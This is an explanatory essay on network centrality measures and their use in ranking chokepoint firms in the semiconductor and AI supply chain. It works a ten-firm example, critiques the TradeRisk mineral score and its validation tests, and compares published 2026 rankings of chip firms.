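The other six firms score 0. White and Borgatti's formula halves every total to match Freeman's scores for undirected graphs, but their first examples count whole paths, as this one does. Halving does not change the ranking. White and Borgatti also worked out the highest score any firm could have in a graph with the same numbers of buyers and sellers. Here it is 33, so designer 1 has about 39 per cent of the maximum.

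Freeman treated betweenness as a measure of control, because a person who passes messages between two others can withhold or distort them. According to *Network Centrality Metrics Based on Unrestricted Paths, Walks and Cycles* (2025), the sociologist David Krackhardt also linked it closely to social power. Betweenness therefore seems better suited to finding firms that would be dangerous if captured than firms whose failure would be costly.

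The six zeros are a serious problem. A firm can lie between two others only if the data include at least one of its suppliers and one of its buyers. The optics maker has no recorded supplier, so it scores 0, the same as a cloud at the other end of the chain. Adding a single edge from the company that sells it glass would raise its betweenness from 0 to 7, although nothing in the industry had changed. The real optics maker, Carl Zeiss SMT, is exposed to this error because commercial databases are likely to miss its private suppliers. A regulator who ranked chip firms by betweenness could easily find one of the hardest firms to replace at the bottom of the list.

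Counting only shortest paths also causes problems further downstream. Suppose designer 2 starts selling through a distributor, which passes on all its chips to cloud 3. The route through designer 2 is now one step longer than the route through designer 1. Designer 1 therefore gets all the credit for paths to cloud 3 that the two designers used to share, and its score rises from 13 to 15. The distributor scores only 1, for the path from designer 2 to cloud 3, even though it handles every chip that designer 2 makes. Mark Newman's *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks* describes the same oddity in general terms, noting that a node gets no credit for being on a route even slightly longer than the shortest one.

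Most graph software treats an edge weight as a distance when it computes shortest paths. A $10 billion sale therefore counts as a very long distance, and the calculation routes around it. Analysts can avoid this by using the reciprocal of the weight, which makes larger sales count as shorter distances, but then they have to defend the idea that a supplier is "nearer" to a customer who spends more.

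Freeman's third family, *closeness*, also depends on shortest paths. A firm's closeness is 1 divided by the sum of its distances to all the others. No firm in this graph can reach all nine others by following the edges. For example, no path leads from the optics maker to a memory maker. Missing distances count as infinite, so all ten firms score 0.

### What each measure assumes about flow

The trouble with shortest paths is a case of a more general problem. In *Centrality and Network Flow*, Borgatti (2005) argued that every centrality measure implicitly assumes how something moves through a network. The paper classifies flows by their route and their method of spread. Traffic may follow shortest paths, longer paths that never visit a node twice, or trails that never use an edge twice, or it may wander without restriction. A parcel moves by transfer, so it is in one place at a time. Gossip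 spreads by replication, since the person who passes it on still has it, and a broadcast reaches all of a node's neighbours at once.

A centrality measure can be understood as a forecast, for example of how often traffic will pass through a node. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* names this as one of two basic questions in Borgatti's approach, along with how long things take to reach a node. The forecast holds for the kind of flow the formula assumes. Borgatti used simulations to show that off-the-shelf formulas give the "wrong" answer for other flows, and added that the most common measures don't suit most of the flows researchers usually care about.

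Shortest-path betweenness suits a courier who always takes the quickest route. Researchers have proposed alternatives for other kinds of traffic. *Centrality in valued graphs* (Freeman, Borgatti and White, 1991) bases a version of betweenness on the largest flow that a network can carry between two nodes. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) explains that this version lets traffic use long routes as well as short ones, and that the weakest edge on a route limits how much the route can carry. A node scores highly if a large part of the maximum flow between other nodes goes through it.

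This is closer to how an economy works, and it would give the distributor proper credit. But it only works if the same thing flows along the whole route. In the chip industry, the optics maker sells mirrors, the lithography maker sells machines, the foundry sells processors and the clouds sell computing time. An analyst can't compare a capacity of twenty machines a year on one edge with two million processors a year on the next without knowing how many processors a machine can print.

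Newman's random-walk version lets traffic move at random along any route. Abeltino and colleagues call it one of the most informative measures of this type but say its main limitation is the amount of computation it needs. That shouldn't matter much for chips, because a graph of a few thousand firms is small by current standards. The bigger obstacle is that the standard formula ignores the direction of edges, so it would let a mirror travel from the foundry back to the optics maker.

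None of these models describes manufacturing. A courier needs only one open road, so a second road makes the trip safer. Designer 1 cannot ship an accelerator without both processors from the foundry and memory from a memory maker, so a second *necessary* input makes production riskier. The graph represents a second road and a second necessary input the same way, as one more arrow pointing at designer 1. This is the main reason to be suspicious of any position score in a supply chain, including the more sophisticated ones.

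### Scores that depend on other scores

Degree stops at a firm's direct customers. A natural way to go further is to let a firm's score depend on the scores of its customers, which depend on the scores of their customers, and so on. The oldest version is *eigenvector centrality*. If scores pass from buyers to suppliers,

x(i) = (1 ÷ λ) × Σ a(i, j) × x(j), summed over all j,

where x(i) is the score of firm i and λ, the largest eigenvalue of the graph, is roughly the factor by which scores grow each time they pass along the edges.

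This formula fails in the example because it divides by the growth factor λ, which is 0 here. If each firm starts with one point and each supplier's new score is the sum of its buyers' old scores, the points move upstream each round. The longest chain has four steps, so no points are left after five rounds.

Real supplier graphs contain loops, because chip designers rent computing time from clouds. Loops make the calculation work again, but the result is still not useful, because one modest rental contract can determine the entire ranking. For example, if cloud 1 rents computing time to designer 1, the formula gives the same score to seven firms (the two in the loop and the five upstream of it) and 0 to designer 2 and clouds 2 and 3.

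*Katz centrality*, which the statistician Leo Katz introduced in 1953, avoids the collapse by giving every firm a small score to begin with:

x(i) = 1 + α × Σ a(i, j) × x(j), summed over all j.

The number α sets how much a customer's score counts towards its supplier's. In a graph with loops, α must stay below 1 ÷ λ, or the scores grow without limit. Every supplier receives a full copy of each customer's score, multiplied by α at each step.

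Which firm ranks first depends on α. Below 0.25, designer 1 does, because it has the most direct customers and distant ones hardly count. Between 0.25 and about 0.81, the foundry and memory maker 1 tie for first. Above 0.81, the optics maker ranks first. Customs records and company accounts cannot show which α is right, so an analyst who reports only one value is in effect choosing which firm ranks first.

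*PageRank*, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, divides scores instead of copying them. A page with four outgoing links passes a quarter of its score along each. For a supplier graph, with scores following the goods from supplier to buyer,

x(i) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ a(j, i) × x(j) ÷ (out-degree of j), summed over all j with at least one buyer.

The 0.85 is conventional. In the original model, a web surfer clicks a random link 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends on it.

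The optics maker has no suppliers, so it gets only the fixed 0.15. The lithography maker gets 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.278, and the foundry gets 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.278 = 0.386. Designer 1 receives half the foundry's score, half of memory maker 1's and all of memory maker 2's:

0.15 + 0.85 × (0.193 + 0.075 + 0.150) = 0.505.

Cloud 3 receives a third of that and all of designer 2's 0.378, and ends up with 0.614, the highest score in the graph.

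Any score that reaches a cloud is lost, because the clouds have no buyers to pass it on to. Most software shares the lost score equally among all the nodes, which multiplies every score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Exposure and importance

PageRank in this direction measures exposure, which is why a customer with nothing downstream of it comes first and the sole maker of an indispensable part comes joint last. Cloud 3 buys from both designers, so trouble from anywhere upstream can reach it. *Systemic trade-risk of critical resources* (Klimek, Obersteiner and Thurner, 2015) also uses PageRank to measure exposure. In TradeRisk, the paper's score for mineral imports, PageRank represents the chance that a supply shock in one country will affect another.

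Measuring importance requires passing scores the other way, from buyers to suppliers. *Reversed PageRank*, which some physicists call CheiRank, does this by dividing each buyer's score among the firms it buys from. The calculation is like sending out auditors who each start at a random firm, visit one of its suppliers at random, then one of that supplier's suppliers, and so on, with a 15 per cent chance of stopping after each visit. The more often auditors arrive at a firm, the higher its score.

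The table shows the results in both directions and the simpler scores. The Katz scores use α = 0.5 and pass from buyers to suppliers.

| Firm | Buyers | Suppliers | Betweenness | Katz | PageRank | Reversed PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optics maker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.150 | **0.547** |
| Lithography maker | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.50 | 0.278 | 0.468 |
| Foundry | 2 | 1 | 10 | **3.00** | 0.386 | 0.374 |
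| Memory maker 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | **3.00** | 0.150 | 0.374 |
| Memory maker 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.150 | 0.283 |
| Designer 1 | **3** | **3** | **13** | 2.50 | 0.505 | 0.469 |
| Designer 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.378 | 0.214 |
| Cloud 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.293 | 0.150 |
| Cloud 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.293 | 0.150 |
| Cloud 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | **0.614** | 0.150 |

When the direction of the links is reversed, Cloud 3 falls from first place to joint last and the optics maker rises. Software can run either calculation and labels both "PageRank", so readers of a published ranking should check which direction it uses.

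Edge direction may explain a strange result on real data. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of AI organisations from news stories, press releases and company blogs. When the graph included only links in which one organisation supplies another, OpenAI had the highest PageRank. Nvidia came eighth among the fifteen best-connected organisations, just behind Snowflake, a data-storage company, although Nvidia's failure would surely hurt AI more. The ranking makes more sense if the scores followed the edges from supplier to recipient, the usual default, because OpenAI buys from many suppliers and Nvidia mostly sells.

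Reversed PageRank gives a more sensible order in the example, but part of the optics maker's lead comes from the arithmetic. A sole supplier to a firm with no other suppliers gets 0.15 plus 85 per cent of its customer's score, which exceeds the customer's score whenever that score is below 1. Scores therefore rise with every step up a chain of sole suppliers, from 0.374 at the foundry to 0.468 at its supplier and 0.547 at the optics maker. If a researcher added the optics maker's glass supplier, it would take first place with 0.615, and a firm that alone supplied the glassmaker would overtake it in turn, so first place depends on where the data end. The formula also doesn't account for how soon a loss of supply would take effect. A foundry can go on using its lithography machines long after a designer without memory has stopped shipping.

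### SpringRank and height in the chain

*SpringRank* measures only how far upstream a firm is. De Bacco, Larremore and Moore (2017), in *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks*, replace each edge with a spring that is relaxed when its upper end is exactly one level above its lower end. The positions s(i) are those that minimise the total energy in the springs,

½ × Σ a(i, j) × (s(i) − s(j) − 1)², summed over all pairs i and j.

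In the ten-firm graph, every spring can be at its rest length. With the clouds set at level 0, the designers are at 1, the foundry and both memory makers at 2, the lithography maker at 3 and the optics maker at 4.

De Bacco and colleagues designed SpringRank for hierarchies such as animal dominance, sports leagues and the hiring of academics by universities. They object that PageRank and its relatives give high scores to a few nodes and reveal little about the rest. The example supports this objection, since three quite different suppliers tie at the minimum score of 0.150. SpringRank can also handle loops, which is useful in an industry where cloud providers also sell to chip designers.

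It assumes, however, that firms mostly deal with others about one level away. If the optics maker also starts to sell inspection equipment directly to the foundry, the new spring pulls the two together. The optics maker's score then falls from level 4 to about 3.3, even though it has gained a customer that depends on it.

A firm's height in the supply chain is also different from its importance. Among the better-connected organisations in their graph, Cen and colleagues found that TSMC had the highest SpringRank for supply links, at 1.60. That fits its importance, but the next places went to Groq, a maker of specialised AI chips, and three fairly small cloud companies, Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN. All four scored above Broadcom, which helps Google make its accelerators. An analyst can use SpringRank to sort firms into layers or find edges recorded the wrong way round, but shouldn't use it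 to decide which firms to watch.

### One foundry and two memory makers

The most worrying result in the table is the tie between the foundry and memory maker 1. If memory maker 1 stopped production, memory maker 2 could take over at least some of its business, but no firm could do the same for the foundry. Both get 3.00 from Katz and 0.374 from reversed PageRank because they sell to the same two designers. Any score that depends only on a firm's buyers, their buyers and so on downstream must give the two firms the same result. Betweenness is 10 for the foundry and 0 for memory maker 1, but only because the foundry has recorded suppliers and memory maker 1 has none.

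Reversed PageRank makes the problem worse by dividing each buyer's score. Designer 1 has three suppliers, so it passes a third of its score to each, as if processors and memory were interchangeable and it could replace a missing foundry with more memory. The sums for the foundry and memory maker 1 are identical:

0.15 + 0.85 × (0.469 ÷ 3 + 0.214 ÷ 2) = 0.374.

The division can also move a score in the wrong direction. Before memory maker 2 entered the market, designer 1 had only two suppliers and passed half its score to each, so the foundry scored 0.440. When memory maker 2 entered, the foundry's score fell by about 15 per cent, even though the foundry was no easier to replace.

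A simple fix is for each buyer to pass its full score to every type of input it cannot do without, and to divide the score only among suppliers of the same type. Designer 1 then gives all of its 0.469 to the foundry and half to each memory maker. The foundry rises to 0.730, memory maker 1 gets 0.531 and memory maker 2 gets 0.349, which is the order most engineers would probably choose.

With this repair, buyers pass on more score than they have, so in a graph with loops the totals may grow forever, as they can with Katz. Someone also has to label every edge with what it carries and, as with input shares, mark the essential inputs. Even then, memory maker 1 gets all of designer 2's score for memory, because designer 2 has no other recorded source. The graph would look the same whether designer 2 could switch to memory maker 2 in a month or needed two years to redesign its chip.

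## The TradeRisk measure for mineral trade and what its tests showed

The ten-firm example can show that two formulas disagree, but finding out which is right requires comparing centrality scores with events outside the graph. In 2015, Klimek and colleagues made such a comparison for minerals, using thirteen years of prices. Their score, TradeRisk, estimates how exposed a country is to supply shocks in one mineral.

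### How the score works

The researchers took 71 minerals from the US Geological Survey's annual summaries and built a separate trade network for each, using UN Comtrade data on 107 countries from 2000 to 2012. Each edge records the dollar value that one country sold to another in a year. Where buyer and seller reported different values, the researchers used the larger. They dropped flows that made up no more than 1 per cent of the buyer's imports.

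The calculation starts by turning dollars into risk-weighted shares. The edge from exporter i to importer j gets the weight

V(i, j) = (1 − stability of i ÷ 100) × (j's imports from i ÷ j's total imports).

Stability is a World Bank index of political stability from 0 to 100, where higher values mean greater stability. If a country buys 40 per cent of its cobalt from an exporter with a stability of 25, the weight is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

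PageRank then passes risk along these edges, from exporters to importers:

P(i) = (1 − α) + α × Σ V(j, i) × P(j) ÷ k(j), summed over all j,

where k(j) is the number of countries that j exports to. After scaling these scores and averaging them over the years, Klimek and colleagues multiply each by the country's import reliance, the share of its consumption that net imports supply:

TradeRisk of i = P(i) × import reliance of i.

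A country that needs no imports therefore has no TradeRisk, however unstable its trading partners are.

The number α sets how far risk spreads. Klimek and colleagues set it to 0.85 ÷ λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network. In their preprint, λ lies between about 0.3 and 0.6 for most minerals, so α is greater than 1 and the constant 1 − α is negative. Taken literally, the formula would make every score negative. Replacing 1 − α with any positive constant, such as 1, avoids this problem in a program, because the constant multiplies all the scores equally and the scaling then removes it.

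### A case with five countries

Suppose country A, with a stability of 20, sells all its ore to B, which has a stability of 90 and resells all of it to C. Country D, which also has a stability of 90, mines its own ore and sells it to E. C and E each buy all their ore from one supplier with a stability of 90, so a score based only on direct trade gives them the same risk, 0.1.

Take a constant of 1 and an α of 1.7, the value for a λ of 0.5. (These chains have no loops, so their own λ is 0 and can't be used to set α.) Before scaling, the scores are:

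- A and D: 1, because they have no suppliers
- B: 1 + 1.7 × 0.8 × 1 = 2.36
- C: 1 + 1.7 × 0.1 × 2.36 = 1.40
- E: 1 + 1.7 × 0.1 × 1 = 1.17

C scores a fifth higher than E because of a country C doesn't trade with. C's TradeRisk is 1.40 if it imports all the ore it uses and 0.70 if its own mines cover half its needs.

In the example, if A's mines close, B has nothing to resell, however well B is governed. Yet the formula multiplies B's score by 0.1 before passing it to C, as if B's stability protected C from trouble in A.

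The division by k(j) is also odd. If A finds a second customer, B's score falls from 2.36 to 1.68, although B still gets all its ore from A. Klimek and colleagues intend this, because they assume that a shock is split among an exporter's customers. That assumption is reasonable for a missing shipment, which only one customer loses, but not for a closed mine.

### The preprint's reversed formula

The preprint's PageRank formula has V(i, j) where the published article has V(j, i). With the preprint's order, countries would receive their scores from their customers, which contradicts its description of the score as a measure of exposure. The preprint also says that shocks spread more easily when λ is small, but it then uses 1 ÷ λ as a measure of resilience, which implies that they spread less easily.

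The version published in *Science Advances* corrects both problems. In it, scores pass from exporters to importers, and a larger λ means that shocks spread more easily. The main correlations are identical in the two versions, so the mistakes were probably in the text rather than the calculations. The published article still has a smaller error. In one place it describes the trade shares as fractions of a country's exports, but the formula divides by imports.

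### Correlations with price volatility

Klimek and colleagues compared TradeRisk with price volatility, the standard deviation of a mineral's yearly price changes, for the United States and the European Union (treated as a single node). They repeated the comparison with simpler scores and with networks they had scrambled. The table gives the correlations; those for the scrambled networks come from the preprint.

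| Score | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| TradeRisk | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| PageRank without import reliance | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Import reliance alone | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Direct suppliers' risk × import reliance | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| TradeRisk, ignoring political stability | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| TradeRisk, sizes of trade flows shuffled | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| TradeRisk, random exporters | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| TradeRisk, random exporters and importers | −0.02 | 0.07 |

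TradeRisk accounts for about 50 per cent of the differences in volatility between minerals in the EU, compared with 23 per cent for import reliance alone. In the United States the gain is much smaller, from 26 to 34 per cent. These percentages are the squared correlations between each measure and volatility.

The researchers also tested whether distant countries matter after controlling for direct suppliers. The partial correlation was 0.68 in the EU and 0.38 in the United States. They conclude that network effects explain "about 96%" of the EU correlation, which is 0.68 divided by the full correlation of 0.71. Squaring the partial correlation is a better guide here too, and it shows that TradeRisk accounts for 46% of the variation that direct suppliers leave unexplained in the EU and 14% in the United States.

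The tests on scrambled networks are the most useful for anyone with incomplete data. Shuffling the sizes of the flows while keeping the same trading partners barely changed the American result, which is encouraging for chip data, where analysts often know that a link exists but not how large it is. But with random trading partners, TradeRisk did far worse than import reliance alone, because multiplying import reliance by a score from the wrong network destroyed most of the information in it. Using an inaccurate network can therefore give worse results than using no network at all.

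Klimek and colleagues took the EU's import reliance from a European Commission report that assessed only 41 materials. With about that many data points, the true correlation for the EU could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8.

A separate result casts doubt on using λ itself as a warning sign. Minerals that American, British and European agencies rated as riskier tended to have a lower λ (a correlation of −0.32), which is supposed to mean that shocks spread less easily. Klimek and colleagues suggest that this is because concentrated production leaves fewer countries trading in loops. In the extreme case, a single exporter supplies everyone and buys from no one, so the network has a λ of 0 and appears perfectly resilient. EUV lithography, which has one seller, has roughly this structure.

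### What the tests leave open

The weakest part of the test is the price, which Klimek and colleagues calculated by dividing the value of a region's own exports of a mineral by their weight. Beryllium has the highest TradeRisk in the EU, which imports most of what it uses, but the "EU price" of beryllium is what European exporters received for it. A region that relies on imports may export only a few small lots, so its average export price can vary widely. This could produce some of the correlation without any supply shock. The partial correlations reduce the problem by controlling for a score that includes import reliance, but minerals that few countries trade could still have both unusual networks and erratic prices.

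The tests also compared trade networks with price changes from the same years, so they don't show whether the measure can forecast volatility. In a 2015 announcement by IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Obersteiner worked, Thurner said that understanding these networks helps to "explain and possibly predict" price volatility, but the paper tested only whether they help explain it.

Most importantly for a watch list, TradeRisk ranks minerals by the risk they pose to an importer. After beryllium, the EU's highest score is for indium, and the highest American score is for thallium. Many high-scoring minerals are by-products of other mining, so their supply may not rise when demand does. For example, nearly all indium comes from zinc mines, and zinc miners won't necessarily dig more zinc because indium is scarce. The correlations support the idea that indirect links contain information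 that direct links miss, at least for the EU. But none of them tests whether one exporter matters more than another, so they don't validate any ranking of suppliers.

### A score for exporters

Ten years later, Klimek, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries*, added a score that does rate exporters. A country's *influence* is how much it contributes to other countries' trade risk. They calculated it for 168 product codes, from rare-earth compounds to magnets and electronics, using BACI data from 2007 to 2023. They used a language model to suggest which products go into which others, and kept the links that trade patterns supported. China combines low risk with high influence, as one would expect of the country that refines more than 91 per cent of the world's rare earths.

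The new risk formula no longer divides by the number of customers, so each dependent customer counts in full toward an exporter's score. The formula still seems to have the earlier problem with the order of its indices. As printed, it adds up other countries' dependence on country c, while the text describes the result as c's own vulnerability. The findings for China fit that description better than they fit the printed formula.

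This study comes closer to a forecast than the first because Klimek, Baum and colleagues compared risk in 2008–2011 with the change in countries' export strength by 2020–2023. They measured export strength as revealed comparative advantage, which is a product's share of a country's exports divided by its share of world exports. Countries with higher network risk in the inputs to their strongest products gained less export strength (a coefficient of −0.37, with an error of 0.08). Countries with few direct suppliers of those inputs tended to gain more (0.26), so supplier concentration and network risk can have opposite relationships with later export strength.

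Risk comes before the outcome in this design, but the researchers fitted the model to all the data and held none back for testing. They also controlled for each country's group of similar countries, and they formed those groups using data up to 2023, which a forecaster in 2011 would not have had. The influence score is untested because the researchers didn't check whether high-influence countries do more damage when they stop exporting.

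### Removing countries from the network

Another way to test a ranking is to remove the top-ranked countries from the network and measure how much of it stays connected. Wei, Xie and Zhou (2021), in *Robustness of the international oil trade network under targeted attacks to economies*, did this for crude oil trade from 1988 to 2017. They ranked economies by twelve measures, removed them from the top down, and recorded what share of all economies stayed in the largest connected group. Their robustness score is the average of that share over the sequence of removals. It is about 0.5 if removing each economy disconnects no others, and lower if the network breaks up.

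Removing economies at random gave a robustness of 0.4 to 0.5, while removing them in ranked order gave less than 0.3 for most of the rankings. Robustness fell the most, to about 0.2, when economies were ranked by how many trading partners they had within their own cluster of close partners.

The country rankings make those results look less favorable to centrality. The Netherlands, which pumps little oil but has a large oil port trade, ranked first in 2017 by both PageRank and betweenness. Saudi Arabia wasn't in the top ten on either measure, though it came fifth by number of customers, a much simpler score. The PageRank ranking closely followed the number of countries an economy buys from (a correlation of 0.93) and was only weakly related to the number it sells to (0.27), so it is mostly a ranking of importers.

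Two design choices help explain this. Wei and colleagues gave every edge the same weight, so a route with one tanker a year counts as much as a route with a thousand. *More Links but Fewer Effective Routes*, a study of trade in lithium, cobalt and nickel, points out that a network can gain many small links while a few routes still carry most of the value. Wei and colleagues also count an economy as "connected" as long as it has one trading partner left, even if it gets almost no oil. They acknowledge that their measure covers the network's structure and not how well it works. Their test shows that removing well-connected countries disconnects a network, which is close to true by definition.

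They also deleted "Other Asia, nes", the row that stands for Taiwan, which hardly matters for crude oil but would for chips.

### Well connected or hard to replace

In 2025 the University of Virginia began a series of papers on the materials used in microelectronics, which gradually moved from counting connections to looking for exporters that would be hard to replace. The April paper covers 18 materials, including boron, gallium and the rare gases used in chipmaking. It finds that trade data often make supply look less concentrated than geological data do, because materials pass through several exporters on their way to the user. Turkey has the largest known boron deposits, for example, but the United States dominates exports of refined borax. Trade data also can't show who depends on whom for gallium alone, because gallium shares a customs code with indium, niobium and several other metals.

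In May, a University of Virginia paper simulated the loss of the best-connected countries. For many key materials, removing the top 10 per cent broke up the whole network. As with the oil study, this result is limited because it doesn't measure how much material went missing.

The June paper from the University of Virginia used trade data from 2017 to 2024 to rank countries by the shock their removal would cause. It also found that the United States depends heavily on processed inputs from China, Britain, Germany and the rest of the EU, while China relies on Myanmar and Thailand. Both depend heavily on Brazil.

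The July paper from the University of Virginia looked for countries that both have a large effect on trade and export an unusual mix of goods. It put the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Turkey among the hardest exporters to replace. This approach makes sense because a country that sells something few others sell probably has few substitutes. But an unusual export mix is only a rough sign that a country is hard to replace, which may be why the method gives China too little weight. A country that exports many goods can have an ordinary-looking mix and still be the only large source of several of them.

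In *UniqueRank*, Cai, Miller and colleagues (2025) account for replacement when they test the effect of removing a node. They look for a similar node nearby that could take over the removed node's links, then measure how much longer the network's shortest paths become. They rank nodes with a version of PageRank that gives higher scores to nodes whose attributes differ from their neighbours'. In real terrorist, social and supply-chain networks, removing the nodes it ranked highest often did more lasting damage than removing those ranked highest by other measures.

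The comparison with neighbours doesn't suit a supplier graph, though. SK Hynix and Micron could partly replace each other, but they aren't neighbours because they don't trade with each other. Each is linked to chip designers, from which it differs completely, so it would look unique. A version for chips would have to compare a firm with others that sell the same input.

Out-of-sample tests, in which a score must predict data its designers did not use, are still rare for critical minerals. *Structural Evolution and Cascading Propagation of Supply Risk*, which studies the nickel industry, notes that assessments of these supply networks rely mostly on static measures of structure or on overall performance. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026), which simulates the car industry, tested a model on firms that were not used to build it. The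 model gave a failing customer a higher risk than a surviving one in 75 per cent of comparisons, but the failures were also simulated.

### Adapting TradeRisk to AI hardware

Applying TradeRisk to AI suppliers would mean replacing countries with firms, which also changes the kind of goods the network has to track. TradeRisk follows one mineral at a time and leaves out the products made from it, whereas the goods in the chip supply chain change at every step. The closest equivalent of an import share is the percentage of a buyer's supply of a particular essential input that comes from one firm.

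The rule for α would also need replacing. Countries often trade the same mineral back and forth, which creates the loops that make λ useful, but a supplier graph has few such loops. As with Katz centrality, it would be better to set α by hand and report results for several values.

To adapt TradeRisk to AI suppliers, an analyst would replace political instability with a hazard for each firm, such as the yearly chance of an outage lasting more than three months. The analyst could estimate it from earthquake maps, fire records, company finances and pending export controls. The hazard should apply only once, at the firm where the trouble starts. If the formula also applied it at every later step, as TradeRisk does, ASML's reliability would appear to protect TSMC from a failure at Carl Zeiss SMT. Scoring each firm separately would also miss shared hazards, such as an earthquake in Taiwan that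 could stop both TSMC's chip factories and its packaging plants.

Lost compute would replace price as the outcome. The price of an accelerator can jump because demand is booming, with no supplier in trouble. The score would also have to credit losses to the supplier that caused them, as influence does, instead of to the buyers that suffer them. In its simplest form,

expected loss from supplier s = h(s) × L(s),

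where h(s) is the yearly chance of an outage and L(s) is the compute that all buyers together would lose. Suppose one supplier has a 1 per cent chance of an outage that would cost 2 million H100-equivalents, and another has a 10 per cent chance of one that would cost 200,000. Both have an expected loss of 20,000 a year, but a regulator would have good reason to watch the first more closely, because buyers could probably cover the smaller loss from stocks and spare capacity.

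The new outcome would be harder to test because long stoppages at leading chip suppliers are rare, whereas Klimek and colleagues could calculate a price for each mineral in every year.

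## Published rankings of chip and AI firms, and the effect of missing links

Three studies published in 2026 scored chip and AI firms by their position in a network, and they put different firms at the top. Most of the disagreement comes from how the researchers collected and counted links, so comparing the rankings gives a good idea of how much incomplete data can distort a supplier graph.

### Three rankings from 2026

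Graham, Dani and Gregoriou (2026) built a network of 122 firms and 140 links for *Strategic bottlenecks in the semiconductor industry supply chain*. They started with the firms in two Bloomberg share indices, which track the 30 largest chip firms listed in the United States and 20 of the largest worldwide, then looked up those firms' suppliers and customers in Bloomberg's supply-chain database.

Graham and colleagues ranked the firms by betweenness. TSMC came first with a score of 4,850, followed by Mentor Graphics (2,848), Cadence (2,441) and Synopsys (2,378). Mentor is now Siemens EDA, so the three main design-software firms ranked second to fourth. Tokyo Electron and Lam Research, which make factory equipment, came next, followed by Nvidia (1,756) and ASML (1,201). One method of finding a cut-off gave fifteen firms and another gave eight. Graham and colleagues chose the eight and call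 them the industry's bottlenecks.

Köse and colleagues extracted their network from companies' web pages and tracked how it changed over time. Nvidia's betweenness climbed steeply from 2022 and TSMC's has risen since 2020, while Intel's and Arm's fell. They also found that centrality dropped in most regions during the chip shortage of 2021–22, when one might expect bottlenecks to stand out more. They can't explain this drop. The shortage may have broken up old hierarchies, or firms may have changed how they reported their relationships. The second explanation is hard to rule out, because a company that stops mentioning a customer on its website looks the same in the data as one that has lost the customer.

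Cen and colleagues cover much more of the AI industry. They ran Google searches on 36 AI model developers for each month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The cleaned network has 4,520 organisations. Google has the most links (1,345), followed by Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). TSMC is outside the top fifteen, but it ranks first by SpringRank, which measures how far upstream a firm is. ASML is in none of the paper's main ranking tables.

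| Firm | Betweenness (Graham and colleagues) | Betweenness trend (Köse and colleagues) | Number of links (Cen and colleagues) | SpringRank (Cen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 1st | Rising since 2020 | Not in top 15 | 1st |
| Siemens EDA (Mentor) | 2nd | – | Not in top 15 | Not in top 6 |
| Nvidia | 7th | Rising steeply from 2022 | 2nd | Not in top 6 |
| ASML | 8th | – | Not in top 15 | Not in top 6 |
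| SK Hynix | 10th | – | Not in top 15 | Not in top 6 |
| Intel | Not in top 15 | Falling | Not in top 15 | Not in top 6 |
| Google | Not in top 15 | – | 1st | Not in top 6 |
| OpenAI | Not in top 15 | – | 4th | Not in top 6 |

A regulator who read only one of these columns would come away with a very different list from a regulator who read another.

### Who got into the sample

The fifteen best-connected organisations in Cen and colleagues' network are all among the 36 names the researchers searched for, and so are the top fifteen by supply links alone. Those 36 names make up less than 1 per cent of the organisations in the network, so the ranking mostly reflects which names the researchers searched for.

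Cen and colleagues did not search for the firms that turned up along the way. A link from ASML to TSMC therefore enters the data only if a document about one of the 36 starting names, such as Nvidia, happens to mention it. Nvidia is on that list and TSMC is not, which could explain much of the gap between their rankings. Search terms such as "partnership", "investment" and "acquisition" also favoured announcements. In the paper's examples of close relationships, ASML appears as the lead investor in a funding round for Mistral, a French model developer that is one of the 36. Cen and colleagues acknowledge all this and warn that their choice of starting names skews every ranking.

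Graham and colleagues' sample has the opposite gap. It covers the chip industry's large listed firms fairly well but leaves out most of their suppliers, as the researchers acknowledge. Carl Zeiss is included, but its only recorded partner is ASML, so its betweenness must be 0, like that of the optics maker in the ten-firm example.

The researchers also consulted a panel of twelve people from British industry and government. One panellist called shortages of EUV machines the biggest chokepoint for the most advanced chips. Another pointed to makers of advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the chip pattern. ASML, which makes the EUV machines, ranked only eighth by betweenness, and no photoresist maker was in the top fifteen.

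TSMC was nearly left out of Köse and colleagues' network. They kept only firms that appeared reliably in the web archive they used, and for technical reasons the archive had no copy of TSMC's site. Because TSMC is so important, they collected its press releases and news pages themselves and added it by hand. That was the right decision, but it only works for a firm that everyone already knows about. If the archive had missed a photoresist maker, probably nobody would have noticed.

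### What counts as a link

In Cen and colleagues' data, the weight of an edge is roughly the number of months in which a document reported the relationship. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, for example, appears in all 48 months. IREN, a fairly small cloud company, has a total weight of 170, compared with 158 for TSMC, even though the industry plainly depends more on TSMC. About 80 per cent of the monthly links rest on a single document, so one journalist's choice of story can add or remove an edge.

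The same counting makes the industry look much less concentrated than it is. On Akimitsu's scale, the computing and hardware relationships in Cen and colleagues' data have an HHI of 540, while accelerator sales have an HHI of at least 7,396. The two figures cover different things, since the lower one combines several layers of the supply chain. But Cen and colleagues say that their weights do not measure market strength and that revenue weights would probably show more concentration.

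Köse and colleagues have no weights for their links, and they compute betweenness from supply, partnership and ownership links combined. This makes Nvidia's rise hard to interpret, because a small company has more reason to advertise a partnership with Nvidia in 2024 than in 2019, even if the partnership involves few chips. Nvidia has obviously become more important since 2022, so the direction of the trend is believable, but such publicity may have inflated the size of the increase.

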